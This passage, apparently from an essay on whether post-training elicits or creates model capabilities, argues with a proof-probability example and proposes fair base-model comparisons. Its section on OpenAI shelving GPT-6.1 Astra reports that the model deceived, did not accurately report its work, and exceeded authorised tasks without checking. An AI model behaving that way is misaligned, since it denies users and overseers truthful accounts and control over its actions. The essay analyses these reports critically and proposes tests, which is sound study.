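Suppose such a proof is correct and needed 12 separate ideas. If the base model would have found each idea 10% of the time, it would have found all 12 about once in a trillion attempts. If post-training raises the chance of each idea to 80%, the model finds all 12 about 7% of the time. As with the string functions, post-training would have elicited parts the base model could already produce, but it would also have given the model its first realistic chance of finding the whole proof. Calling this "only elicitation" would leave out that second effect, which is the one that matters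 to a mathematician.

The fact that a problem was open also doesn't prove that RL created the ability to solve it. Some problems stay open because few people have worked on them, or because the solution combines methods from two fields that no single person knows well. A base model was trained on text from both fields, so it might also have found the solution if given a million attempts and a program to check its proofs.

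A fair test would give the base model the same tools, checker and amount of computation as the finished model. "Elicitation" would be a good description only if the base model also succeeded.

### A more capable model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI's internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety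 systems, confirmed that the model had fallen short in staying within scope and in telling users about its work.

As the orthogonality thesis would suggest, greater capability evidently doesn't bring the intended behaviour with it. The case is weaker evidence for the pretraining claim, because the reports don't include test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra or identify which stage of training caused the problem.

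Capability and behaviour may not have changed independently. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Jain said that the model had improved in some respects and was less inclined to avoid tasks. Rewarding a model for finishing long tasks could plausibly make it more skilled, more persistent and more willing to exceed its instructions at the same time, though it is speculation that this happened with this model.

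OpenAI could test this by training the same base model again until it stays within its instructions, then comparing the two versions on tasks where staying within scope makes no difference. If they did equally well, that would strongly support the pretraining claim at a scale that no outside researcher can reach.
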